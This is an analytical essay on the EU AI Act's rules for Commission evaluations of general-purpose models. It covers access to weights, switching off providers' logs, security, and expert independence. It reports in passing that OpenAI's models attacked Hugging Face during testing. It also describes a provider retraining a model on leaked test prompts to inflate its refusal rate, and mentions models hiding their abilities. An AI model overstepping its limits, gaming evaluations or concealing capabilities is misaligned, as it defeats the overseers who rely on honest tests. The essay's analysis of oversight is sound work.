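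Both regimes could apply to the same code. Suppose a company sells a model and a recruitment tool built on it, and the two share much of their code. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Office may want to read that code to check whether the tool complies, and it would have to meet the conditions in Article 74(13). It couldn't avoid them by calling the request an evaluation of the model, because it would then be stating a false purpose. If it wanted to read the same code because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability, Article 92 would apply.

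### What changed after the consultation

The associations commented on the draft of 12 March 2026, which differs in several places from the final text of July. PPC Land quoted much of the draft's access provision, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarised the rest.

| Subject | March draft | Final text | Outcome for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
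| Link to the purpose | No necessity test, as BSA complained | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Partly met; BSA wanted "necessary and proportionate" |
| Source code and weights | Both listed | Both listed | BSA's request to delete them rejected |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" | BSA's request to delete "modify" rejected |
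| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees" | The same, with the words "not limited to" | BSA's request to delete it rejected |
| Logs of the Commission's access | The provider may have to "disable and remove" logging measures | The provider may have to "disable" them | Deletion rejected, wording softened |
| Time for giving access | "timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision | CCIA's request for a stated period met |
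| Real-time information through APIs | The Commission defines the methods and duration | The Commission may first invite the provider to propose other methods | CCIA's request for consultation partly met |

The sentence about objectives is the most useful gain for providers, because it gives them a standard in the Regulation itself that they can measure a decision against. The words "during interaction" also slightly ease BSA's worry about live models. They tie modification to a session with the model, which makes it harder to read the provision as permission to change the model permanently.

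The Commission also added two provisions that neither association had asked for: the minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation. Evaluators probably gained more from the consultation than the industry did. The industry got some procedural improvements, but the Commission kept every form of access on its list.

### The limits on each request

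Although the list is long, the Commission can't demand everything on it in every case, because the access must be appropriate to the purpose it has stated under Article 92(4). "Appropriate" is a fairly weak word, since access may be appropriate even when less intrusive access would be enough. BSA and AI & Partners wanted "necessary" for this reason.

The stronger wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, which allows authorities to request "only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Article 78 names the Commission among the bodies it binds, so CCIA was right to cite it. But that wording doesn't make access to a model a last resort, contrary to what CCIA inferred. Access can be strictly necessary on the first day of an investigation if nothing else would answer the question.

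The Commission might argue that Article 78(2) covers "data", not access to a model. This is plausible if the evaluators only send questions through an API, but not if they receive a copy of the weights, which is a file of numbers and surely data. The Commission also weakened this argument by applying Article 78(2) in the Implementing Regulation to the independent experts who carry out evaluations. It would be strange if the limit bound these experts but not the Commission, which appoints them.

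Proportionality applies whatever the word "data" means. A court would ask whether the access could help answer the stated question, whether a less intrusive form would work equally well, and whether the burden on the provider would still be excessive. Suppose the Commission wants to know how well a model could carry out cyberattacks once someone has removed its refusals. Fine-tuning would help, and an ordinary API might not allow it. But if the evaluators could fine-tune the model just as freely on the provider's servers, the Commission would struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights.

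The alternatives that BSA proposes are most useful to providers here. BSA claims that controlled APIs, joint testing and secure environments can "fully" achieve the AI Office's objectives. That claim is too broad, because an API may lack the function that the evaluators need, and joint testing lets the provider see what the evaluators are looking for. In an individual case, though, a provider has a strong answer to a demand for the file itself if it offers a working environment with the right functions, but not if it offers only a standard API and a general objection.

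### What the Code of Practice requires

BSA also argued that the demand for weights goes beyond the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It wrote that Measure 3.5 of the Code allows signatories to offer evaluators API access, on-premise testing or secure hardware instead of giving them the weights.

The claim is correct as far as it goes. Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on systemic risk, lets the signatory choose how to give access. BSA left out the fourth option, publishing the model's parameters for download, but that is also optional. Nothing else in the chapter requires a signatory to give its weights to an evaluator.

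However, Measure 3.5 deals with monitoring a model after its release. The rules on access for the main evaluations are in Appendix 3, and they go much deeper. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it. Where appropriate, this includes:

- activations;
- gradients, which show how a small change to each number would affect the result;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its next word;
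- the model's written reasoning;
- the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

Appendix 3.5 provides external evaluators with adequate access on the same terms. It keeps the background checks that the Code requires for staff and contractors who might obtain access to unreleased parameters, so the drafters apparently thought some evaluators could obtain such access.

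The Code also undermines BSA's argument that fine-tuning exceeds what an assessment needs. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among the techniques for ensuring that tests don't underestimate a model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow, all BSA members, among the signatories. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk, but a company that has promised to fine-tune its own model to test it can hardly argue that a regulator would never need to do the same.

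Employee-level access also looks less novel, because the Code already uses the access of a company's own evaluation teams as the benchmark for what external evaluators should get. The Regulation's benchmark is compulsory, and it is wider because it covers all employees, not only those who test models.

The Code can't limit the Commission's powers, because it is voluntary and describes how providers can meet their own duties. In a dispute, it would be most useful as evidence of what access is normally enough. If activations, gradients and a helpful-only version suffice for a thorough evaluation under the Code, the Commission should be able to explain what a copy of the weights would add. The Commission could also cite the Code against a provider that had offered it less access than the provider promised its external evaluators.

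### Weights for a question about copyright

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a provider follows its copyright policy, especially its promise not to collect text from websites that have opted out of AI training. The provider answers an information request, but the Commission finds the answer insufficient. It then orders access to the model's weights and gives checking compliance with the policy as its only reason.

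The provider's stronger argument is that access to the weights is not necessary for checking compliance with the copyright duty. A model's weights contain no list of the texts it learned from, and nobody can tell from them whether a crawler, the program that collects web pages, respected an opt-out. The Commission could check this far better from the crawler's code and download records, both of which it can request under Article 91. The provider would gain little from arguing that weights are outside the Act, because compliance with the copyright duty is a valid reason for an evaluation and the weights are part of the model.

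Testing the model could produce some evidence. If it receives the first sentence of an article and continues it word for word for several paragraphs, the article was probably in its training data. But evaluators can run this test through an API, and if the API returns log-probabilities, they can also detect weaker signs of training on a text. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the crawler ignored an opt-out, because the provider might have found the same article on another site without one.

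Small changes to the facts would justify somewhat deeper access. If a filter stops the product from repeating long passages, the evaluators need a version without the filter, but not the weights. If the provider refuses to supply log-probabilities, the Commission has a better case for running the tests on the weights, preferably on the provider's own servers.

The weights would matter much more if the Commission suspected that the provider had not trained the model from scratch. Suppose the provider states that it used only licensed books, but its model behaves very much like another company's open-weight model, which was trained on pirated books. Comparing the two sets of weights could show whether one model was derived from the other, and would be much more reliable than sending questions through an API. The Commission would have to state this suspicion in the reasons for its decision.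 If it cited only "the copyright policy", a court might well annul the decision, even though a better-reasoned order for the same weights could have survived.

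## Keeping the evaluation and the model secure

An evaluation puts both the Commission's tests and the provider's model at risk. The tests lose much of their value once the provider has seen them, and rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to steal the model. The two interests conflict because a provider protects its model partly by recording what everyone does with it, and those records would reveal the tests to the provider.

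### Switching off the logs

A log is a record that a computer system keeps automatically, for example of who connected, when, and what they typed. In Article 2(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission gave itself the power to make a provider disable logging that could "track or record" the Commission's access to the model. It can use this power only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

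The March draft, which PPC Land quoted, said "disable and remove" when referring to logging. A provider can switch disabled logging back on when the evaluators leave, but removing it could have meant uninstalling the software or even deleting existing records, including evidence of an earlier break-in. The final text supports neither reading. It also covers only the Commission's own access (presumably including that of experts working for it), so the provider keeps logging everyone else's.

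How much logging the Commission can switch off depends on what the logs contain. Logs of prompts and answers reveal the tests, but logs of accounts, times and amounts of data reveal much less, so the Commission would usually struggle to show that it needs to switch those off too. The amounts can still hint at the kind of test, since 5,000 sessions of 200,000 tokens each look like long agent tasks rather than short questions. If the evaluators use a published set of questions, the Commission has little reason to disable any logging because there is little to hide.

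Providers also run automatic monitors that read prompts as they arrive and block accounts whose users seem to be planning a crime. A test of a model's hacking skills would probably trigger them. The word "track" seems broad enough to cover a monitor that stores nothing. Even if it isn't, blocking the evaluators' account would impede the evaluation, which Article 2(2) forbids.

With logging disabled, an administrator could still copy the prompts as they pass through the provider's servers. The Commission would need access to the infrastructure to check that the logs were off, and even then it would partly have to trust the provider.

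### Why the Commission wants to hide its tests

Uuk supports the power because a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. Suppose 500 test prompts appear in the provider's logs in the first week. The provider trains the model to refuse those prompts and close variants, and the refusal rate on the test rises from 60% to 98% in the second week. An attacker who phrases the request differently might still succeed as often as before. A provider could also train on the test prompts by accident, if it uses records of past use to train its next model.

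To prevent changes during the evaluation without touching the logs, the Commission could order the provider to keep the tested version and its filters unchanged, and could compare a digital fingerprint of the files at the start and the end. But this wouldn't protect the tests afterwards. The AI Office will want to reuse a good test on the provider's next model and on competitors' models, so it has to keep the questions secret.

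### The case for keeping the logs

CCIA Europe argues that disabling logs conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk. This legal objection is not very strong, since the Commission could hardly fine a provider for obeying its order. The security problem is more serious. If a hacker took over an evaluator's laptop, the provider might not notice, because the Commission had ordered it to disable its logs.

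A thief could extract a model's capabilities without its weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An unlogged account that can draw a million tokens a minute would be very useful for this. The provider should therefore at least count the tokens the account uses, which reveals little about the tests.

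CCIA also warns that providers may have to give logs to data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators. The Commission can't use an implementing regulation to release them from those duties, because such a regulation ranks below laws passed by the Parliament and the Council. If evaluators shared servers with a bank's customers, a provider might be unable to satisfy both the Commission and the bank's regulator. Running a separate copy of the model on separate machines would avoid most such conflicts. CCIA did not name specific provisions, so it is hard to tell how common these conflicts would be.

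Article 92(6) tells the Commission to set the arrangements for evaluations, and keeping tests confidential is part of running one, so BSA's objection that Article 92 doesn't mention logging matters little. BSA's better objection is that without logs, a provider can't verify that the evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. If someone with permission to read the code for a safety filter also copied the training code, a log might be the only evidence.

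The Implementing Regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep a record of its own tests, so if something went wrong during an evaluation, there might be no complete record of it anywhere. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026), and an Article 92 evaluation of hacking skills could carry a similar risk.

### A record that the provider cannot read

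BSA proposes a "jointly agreed logging protocol" but doesn't describe one. It might work like this:

1. The provider keeps logging accounts, times, model versions and amounts of data, and its security staff can read these logs immediately.
2. The system encrypts the prompts and answers as it records them, using a key that only the Commission can use to decrypt them.
3. The provider stores the encrypted record, so the Commission can't quietly change it later.
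4. The Commission decrypts the relevant part if it suspects a breach or if the provider contests a finding.

The encryption would run on the provider's servers, so the Commission would still have to trust the provider not to copy the prompts before encrypting them, as it must when logging is off. The main weakness of BSA's proposal is that the protocol must be "agreed", so a provider could delay the evaluation by refusing to agree. The Commission could consult the provider and then impose the protocol as a condition in the access decision. A provider that offers such a protocol has a good argument that switching off all logging is no longer "necessary".

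CCIA prefers confidentiality commitments and "controlled evaluation environments", in which logging continues. Such an environment keeps the evaluation away from customers, but if the provider's staff administer it, the Commission has only their promise that the tests will stay secret. Article 78 of the Act might give that promise some legal force, because it binds anyone "involved in the application" of the Act to confidentiality and protects investigations as well as trade secrets. Whether a company under evaluation is "involved" in this sense is debatable, so the Commission would do better to write a duty of confidentiality into its decision.

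### Contesting a result without logs

Suppose the Commission reports that a model completed 40 of 500 hacking tasks and concludes that the provider's own testing was inadequate. The provider will want to know which version of the model the evaluators used, what instructions they gave it and how they scored its answers. If the provider's logging was off during the evaluation, it has to get the transcripts from the Commission.

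Under Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation, the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings, which set out the provisional case for a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The draft set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA wanted four weeks. The Commission must give the provider every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. If the findings mention only a summary of the tests, the provider itself might not receive the transcripts. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, but they can't discuss the confidential parts with the engineers who built the model.

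Article 8(5) also excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission might try to classify raw transcripts as internal. That would be a mistake, because the Commission has to prove the infringement, and a court is unlikely to trust a test result if the Commission withheld the only record that could disprove it. A court would have even less reason to trust a result if no record existed. Nothing obliges the Commission to record its tests, but it would be reckless not to do so.

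The Commission could disclose the test questions without giving up all control over them. Article 8(10) allows the provider to use documents from the file only in those proceedings or related ones under the Act, so the provider may not train its next model on them. But these rules cover only proceedings for fines. If an evaluation leads to a request for mitigation under Article 93, the provider has to rely on its general right to see its file under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

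### The theft of model weights

BSA supports its objection to handing over weights by citing *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. According to BSA, the report catalogued 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights and described the weights as valuable targets for states and organised crime. This shows that weights are hard to protect anywhere, but leaves open whether a regulator would protect them worse than a company does.

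More recent reports suggest that the companies' own security is limited. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against attackers working for a state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the story.

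But Anthropic had already conceded much of this in a risk report in August. It described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer meets the security standard needed to stop them.

These reports weaken BSA's contrast between careful developers and risky regulators, but a second copy of the model still adds risk, and how much it adds depends heavily on how long the Commission keeps the weights. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year at the company and 10% a year at the Commission, and the two risks are independent. If the Commission keeps its copy for a year, the chance that someone steals the model from at least one of them during that year rises from 5% to 14.5%. If it deletes the copy after a month, the chance rises to about 5.8%.

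### What Article 78 requires of the Commission

Article 78, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, that it obtains in its work. The Commission may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" in place, and must delete the data as soon as it no longer needs it for the original purpose. For an evaluation, this should mean deleting the weights when the tests end and keeping the transcripts until any dispute over the results is over.

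The Act doesn't define "adequate". A sensible reading would require the Commission to protect weights at least as well as the provider does, since otherwise the transfer would make the model less secure. The Commission has already asked some companies how they protect their models from theft, and it would be embarrassing for it to criticise a provider's security and then store the same model less safely.

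CCIA wanted the Implementing Regulation to include a detailed security rule modelled on Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The final text sets security duties for appointed experts but none for the Commission's own systems. Article 78 still binds the Commission, so the omission leaves no legal gap, but the provider has no express right to inspect the Commission's security before handing anything over.

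By contrast, Gauci (2025), a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 lets companies obstruct regulators simply by asserting that information is confidential, and that it lacks procedures for secure access. The article does lack those procedures, but the criticism about obstruction doesn't fit Article 92 well. Article 78 restricts what the Commission may request and do with information, but doesn't let a provider withhold access by calling the model a trade secret. The Court of Justice took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a data protection case that Gauci discusses. It held that trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal to disclose information, and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

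Article 78(5) creates a less obvious risk by allowing the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. It could well be necessary to share a test result about a dangerous model, but almost never the model's weights.

### Where to run the tests

The Implementing Regulation doesn't specify where an evaluation takes place, so the Commission can set the location in the access decision. The main options differ in what they expose and to whom.

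| Where the model runs | Who might see the tests | Who might lose the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary servers | The provider, even with logging off | The provider |
| Locked-down machines on the provider's premises | The provider, with more difficulty | The provider |
| An independent secure facility | The facility's operator | The provider or the facility |
| The Commission's own servers | Nobody outside the Commission and its experts | The provider or the Commission |

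Locked-down machines are usually the best compromise when an ordinary API is not enough. Some chips can encrypt the data they are processing and let an outsider check which program is running. This makes it much harder for the provider's administrators to read the tests, and it stops the evaluators from taking the weights off the machine. Someone with physical control of the machine still has many ways to attack it.

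Gauci recommends secure facilities, funded by a levy on industry, where experts examine algorithms under confidentiality rules. Examining weights there would still require a second copy, but specialists would guard it. The Commission may need such help. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to design good tests, but protecting a leading model from a foreign intelligence service takes different expertise.

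The Act contains a precedent for inspecting sensitive material on site. Under Article 78(3), when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. The Act has no such rule for general-purpose models, so a provider can't insist on the same treatment, but it can point out that legislators considered on-site inspection good enough for police systems.

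The Commission has the best case for taking a copy of the model when it suspects the provider of tampering, for example by swapping in a safer version during the tests. A copy would also end the dispute over logs, because the tests would not run on the provider's servers. A provider that fights every restriction on logging may therefore give the Commission a reason to ask for the weights. Open-weight models avoid the problems of logging and theft, because the AI Office can download them and test them in private, and their weights are already public.

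### Live data through an API

Under Article 14(4) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission defines the methods and duration when a provider shares live data through an API. For example, the Commission could set up a three-month feed of every alert from the system that monitors a company's internal agents, instead of asking for a new document each week. Article 14(4) doesn't create a separate power to demand the data, so the Commission would still need a legal basis, such as an information request under Article 91.

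The Commission may invite the provider to propose a method for delivering alerts, but doesn't have to. The choice of method affects security. If the provider's system sends the alerts out, the Commission doesn't need access to that system. If the Commission's system connects to the provider's to collect them, a hacker who breaks into one may be able to reach the other. A provider should propose sending the alerts itself, without waiting for an invitation, and offer to remove customers' conversations where the Commission doesn't need them.

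### What outside lawyers and experts can see

Access to the file lets a provider defend itself, but it can also expose another company's secrets. Suppose the Commission suspects that company B secretly built its model from company A's, and evaluates both. If it opens proceedings against B, the file may contain details of A's model. CCIA called the draft's access rules overly broad for this kind of reason.

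Company B itself would see only redacted versions of A's documents. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could see them in full, under conditions that the Commission sets:

- B must name them to the Commission in advance, and none of them may be its employees.
- They may not pass the documents on or use them for anything else.
- The Commission can make them read some or all of the documents at its own premises.
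- If they go to work for B or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access.

The last condition doesn't stop an expert from taking the job, and nobody can delete what the expert remembers, so the protection is weak for a technical trick that fits in one sentence. In exceptional cases, Article 8(4) lets the Commission withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence. Model weights would be an obvious candidate. It would be safer still if the Commission had never copied the weights, because then they could not be in the file.

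Company A has to act quickly to keep its secrets from B. Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for A to mark what is confidential and explain why, and may treat anything A leaves unmarked as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with A's claims, it can announce that it will disclose the information unless A objects within one week. If A objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing it. CCIA asked for extensions in cases with many documents. The Regulation allows extensions of time limits that the Commission sets, but it fixes the one-week objection period itself, so A can't count on getting more time.

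Under Article 9, a company that voluntarily gives the Commission documents also agrees that others may get access to them under Article 8. Redactions and the conditions on outside experts still apply, but a provider that volunteers extra files during an evaluation should first mark any secrets in them.

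## Independent experts who evaluate for the Commission

Under Article 92(2), the Commission can appoint a person, such as a professor who studies cyberattacks, or an organisation, such as a testing institute, as an independent expert. The appointment gives the expert no powers over the provider, so a provider could refuse a demand that came from the expert alone. The Commission still adopts the access decision and decides what to do with the results.

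### Why the AI Office needs outside experts

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan put the unit at 36 people in July, and the *New York Times* put it at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

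A unit of forty people could probably manage a few evaluations a year on the scale of Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI, but not one for every new version of every leading model. The pilot occupies six people for four months, or 24 person-months, which is 5% of the unit's 480 person-months a year. The unit also has other work, such as assessing companies' answers to information requests.

The unit also needs a wide range of skills. A specialist in network security can judge whether a model broke into a server, but probably not whether its advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel used its November meeting to plan work on cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Forty people are unlikely to include several good testers in each of these fields.

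AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030. Even a team that size would sometimes need a specialist for a few weeks.

The Commission already uses outside researchers to develop its methods. In October 2025 its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released six external studies on classifying general-purpose models and assessing their computing power, capabilities and risks. These studies can help the AI Office design an evaluation, but people are still needed to run the tests.

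### The criteria in Article 68(2)

The legislators wrote the criteria in Article 68(2) for members of the scientific panel, and Article 92(2) applies them to every independent expert. In the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 68*, an expert must be able to demonstrate:

- particular expertise and competence in the field of AI;
- independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models;
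- an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

The wording on expertise is loose. A professor who has published on the mathematics of neural networks but has never tested a commercial model has expertise in AI, but would be a poor choice to find out whether a model can hide its abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's response to the March draft, Uuk asked for more specific criteria, such as experience evaluating general-purpose models and a record of independent technical assessments. The Implementing Regulation leaves such criteria to each call for experts.

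Independence is harder to apply, because the Act requires experts to be independent of "any provider", including companies that have nothing to do with the evaluation. If a university hospital sells a program that reads X-rays, it is a provider of an AI system, so on a literal reading none of its employees could test a chatbot company's model. That reading could also disqualify members of the scientific panel, since most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission, and universities sometimes sell software.

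The panel's rules suggest a more sensible test. Article 10(2) of the regulation that set up the panel bars members from being a provider's employee or having a contract with one, but adds the words "which could affect their independence". Without those words, a chatbot subscription would disqualify an expert, because it is a contract with a provider. The same test should apply to experts from outside the panel, because the Act's underlying criterion is the same for both.

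### How the Commission judges independence

In Article 3(1) of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission listed what it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, which presumably means shared with a provider;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

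None of these excludes an expert automatically. The Commission has to consider them and then decide whether the expert is independent.

The Regulation gives no reason why an earlier appointment matters. It could count in an expert's favour, since the Commission has already checked them once, or against an expert who has formed friendships at a company by evaluating it repeatedly. The concern may also be that an expert who depends on Commission contracts for income will reach the conclusions the Commission wants. But the provision is about independence from providers, so the concern about friendships at the company fits the text best.

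The 12 months are counted back from the evaluation, not from the expert's appointment. An expert could join a list of approved experts in January with no ties to any provider, accept a consulting contract in March, and might no longer qualify by June, so the Commission has to check again before each evaluation. Because the period is "at least" 12 months, the Commission can also look back further, but the Regulation doesn't specify how far.

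Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest covering anything that could compromise their independence or reasonably be seen to do so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. When the expert is an organisation, the people who run the tests should each make one too, because the organisation's declaration would not cover personal ties, such as a lead tester's marriage to the provider's head of research.

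Panel members must also update their declarations when circumstances change, and the European Commission must publish those declarations. The Implementing Regulation does not apply either rule to experts from outside the panel. These outside experts must remain independent throughout the appointment, so they ought to report a new tie, but the public may never see what they declared.

The rules became stricter after the consultation. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the March draft covered contracts over 12 months, without the words "at least". Neither PPC Land nor Uuk mentions earlier appointments among the draft's factors. Uuk complained that the draft required no declaration of interest and that the Commission need only take the factors "into account". The Commission kept the "into account" wording.

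### A former employee of the provider

Suppose an engineer left the provider eight months ago and now works for a testing institute. Her employment contract with the provider falls within the 12 months, so the Commission must consider it but may still appoint her.

An expert's former role at the company matters more than when she left. If she designed the safety tests that the AI Office now doubts, she would be evaluating her own work, and the Commission should choose someone else even if she left three years ago. If she worked on an unrelated product, her old job is a much smaller problem, and her knowledge of the company's systems could save weeks.

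Shares in the company may be a bigger obstacle than the old contract. If she still owns €2 million of them, a finding that leads to a recall could cost her far more than the Commission pays her. The phrase "shared ownership" in Article 3(1) describes two companies with the same owner better than it describes a person who owns shares. But she would still have to declare her shares, and the Commission could hardly call her independent unless she sold them first.

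A former employee can also be biased against the provider. If the provider dismissed her and she sued, it could say that she cannot work objectively, as a separate criterion in Article 68(2) requires.

### An institute that receives the provider's computing credits

AI companies sometimes give researchers free use of their models or servers. Uuk argued that the draft focused on formal contracts and so missed these arrangements, along with research funding and advisory board seats. The final text probably covers computing credits, because they usually come with a contract and could count as shared "resources". An unpaid advisory board seat is easier to miss, although the expert should mention it in the declaration.

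The amount should matter. An institute with a budget of €4 million that receives €20,000 of credits can do without them. If it receives €1 million, it might have to dismiss staff should the provider withdraw the credits over a report it disliked. The Commission could ask the institute to give up the credits during the evaluation and pay for the computing itself, but this doesn't help much if the institute expects to need the credits again next year.

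Free use of the model for the evaluation itself is different, because the Commission has ordered the provider to give that access and the institute has no benefit to lose once the evaluation ends.

### An expert who has tested a competitor's model

If a competitor paid the expert for the tests within the last 12 months, the Commission has to take the contract into account, because Article 3(1) covers contracts with "any other provider". The expert might want more work from the competitor, and a harsh report on its rival would not hurt the expert's chances of getting it. This factor affects many of the best-qualified candidates, since experienced testers mostly gained their experience by testing models for the companies that made them. METR, for example, has worked with four of the largest developers.

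An expert who tests one company's model for the Commission may already have tested a competitor's model for the Commission too. That creates no financial tie to the competitor, but it means the expert has seen both companies' secrets. CCIA Europe complained that nothing in the draft prevented one expert from evaluating several competing providers, and the final text doesn't prevent it either. CCIA feared that trade secrets would leak and that "uniform expert advice" could make models less secure.

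The worry about leaks is reasonable, because an expert who has learned how one company detects attacks can't forget it when advising on another company's defences. But a ban would make it harder to compare models. If the AI Office wants to know which of two models is better at hacking, the same people should run the same tests on both, because small differences in set-up can change the result. A large institute could use separate teams where the evaluation requires access to source code or weights, and the same team where both providers only give access through an API.

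A weaker concern is that evaluators who all use the same method might all miss the same flaw. The Commission can avoid this by varying the experts over time.

### A panel member who voted for the alert

Suppose the Commission evaluates a model after a qualified alert and appoints a panel member who voted for that alert. The provider would object that she has already made up her mind, but the factors in Article 3(1) wouldn't help its case much because she has no ties to the provider.

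Under Article 7(4) of the panel's rules, when the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, it must consider whether this could affect her work on the panel and, if so, relieve her of the panel task. It doesn't have to consider whether her panel work could affect the evaluation.

EU law on impartiality fills part of this gap. In *August Wolff* (C-680/16 P, 2019), the Court of Justice annulled Commission restrictions on a medicine. The lead expert on the scientific committee worked for the national authority that had started the procedure and was fighting the manufacturer in court. The Court did not require proof that she was biased, because her position was enough to raise a legitimate doubt about impartiality.

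A member who drafted the alert is in a similar position, and the Commission should not appoint her to test whether she was right. The problem is smaller for a member who only voted for the alert, because she saw reason to suspect a risk but could still find none. Since an alert needs 31 votes, excluding everyone who supported it would leave at most 29 members to choose from, perhaps none with the right skills. The Commission would still be wise to pick an abstainer or an outsider if one is equally good. The members who supplied questions for the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have a milder problem, since asking a question doesn't commit anyone to an answer.

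CCIA wanted to rule out direct appointment from the panel. It argued that the Act doesn't give the panel the task of evaluating models and that the panel's duty to raise alerts could create conflicts. The first argument fails because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The second holds for some members and some evaluations, which is a reason to check each appointment for conflicts.

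CCIA also wanted experts to be independent of the Commission and the Board. An expert who works on the Commission's behalf can't be fully independent of it. But the Commission should let the expert report that a model passed, and the result would be more convincing if the contract left the methods and findings to the expert.

### Stricter rules, and when

Uuk called the draft's criteria weaker than those of EU agencies that assess medicines and food. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency restricts people from serving as experts if the pharmaceutical industry employed them in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare five years of interests, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish these declarations.

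Uuk proposed copying these rules in stages. Few people can do this work and many of them are in the industry, so until 2 August 2028 there would be no restrictions based on past ties, and experts could come straight from a provider. Current ties to any provider of general-purpose models would disqualify an expert from the start. Ties would include funding, computing access and the current interests of close relatives.

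After August 2028, a conflict of interest with any such provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. The Commission would consider ties from 12 to 36 months earlier only if they were to the provider under evaluation, and these would not necessarily disqualify the expert.

| Case | Implementing Regulation | Uuk, until August 2028 | Uuk, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the provider eight months ago, no shares | Commission weighs it | Allowed | Excluded if it creates a conflict |
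| Left the provider two years ago, no shares | Commission may weigh it | Allowed | Commission weighs it |
| Now receives the provider's computing credits | Commission weighs it | Excluded | Excluded |
| Competitor paid for tests six months ago | Commission weighs it | Allowed | Excluded if it creates a conflict |
| Voted for the panel's alert | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

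The comparison with medicines is useful but imperfect. The pharmaceutical industry has existed for more than a century, and Europe has many hospitals and universities where people learn to judge a drug trial without working for a manufacturer. But experience with the most advanced AI models is concentrated in a few companies and the small organisations that test for them. A three-year ban would exclude many of the people who have that experience, and methods change so fast that someone who has been away for three years may be out of date.

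But Uuk's transition goes too far in the other direction. It has no restrictions on past ties, so the engineer from the first example could leave the provider on a Friday and start checking her own tests on Monday. The Regulation is better for her case because it lets the Commission accept one former employee and reject another.

Automatic exclusion is easier to apply and harder for the Commission to make exceptions to. But a provider could exploit it by giving paid work to ten of the best testing organisations every year, which might make most of the field ineligible to evaluate its models or anyone else's. The present text lets the Commission avoid this by giving little weight to small contracts. Under an automatic rule, it would have to argue each time that the contract created no conflict.

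Uuk also proposed that experts should not take a job with a provider of general-purpose models, or form other ties with one, for 12 months after an appointment. This would reduce the temptation to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. The final text contains no such rule, which is strange because even the outside experts who read the Commission's file for a provider must report such a job for three years. The Commission's own evaluator, who may have seen much more, can join the provider right after the evaluation without reporting it.

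### Confidentiality and security

Independent experts must keep sensitive information confidential, protect it from alteration and keep it available to the Commission. Availability matters for test records because the provider may later dispute the result. An institute that runs 5,000 sessions with a model, for example, should not delete the transcripts before the Commission has a copy.

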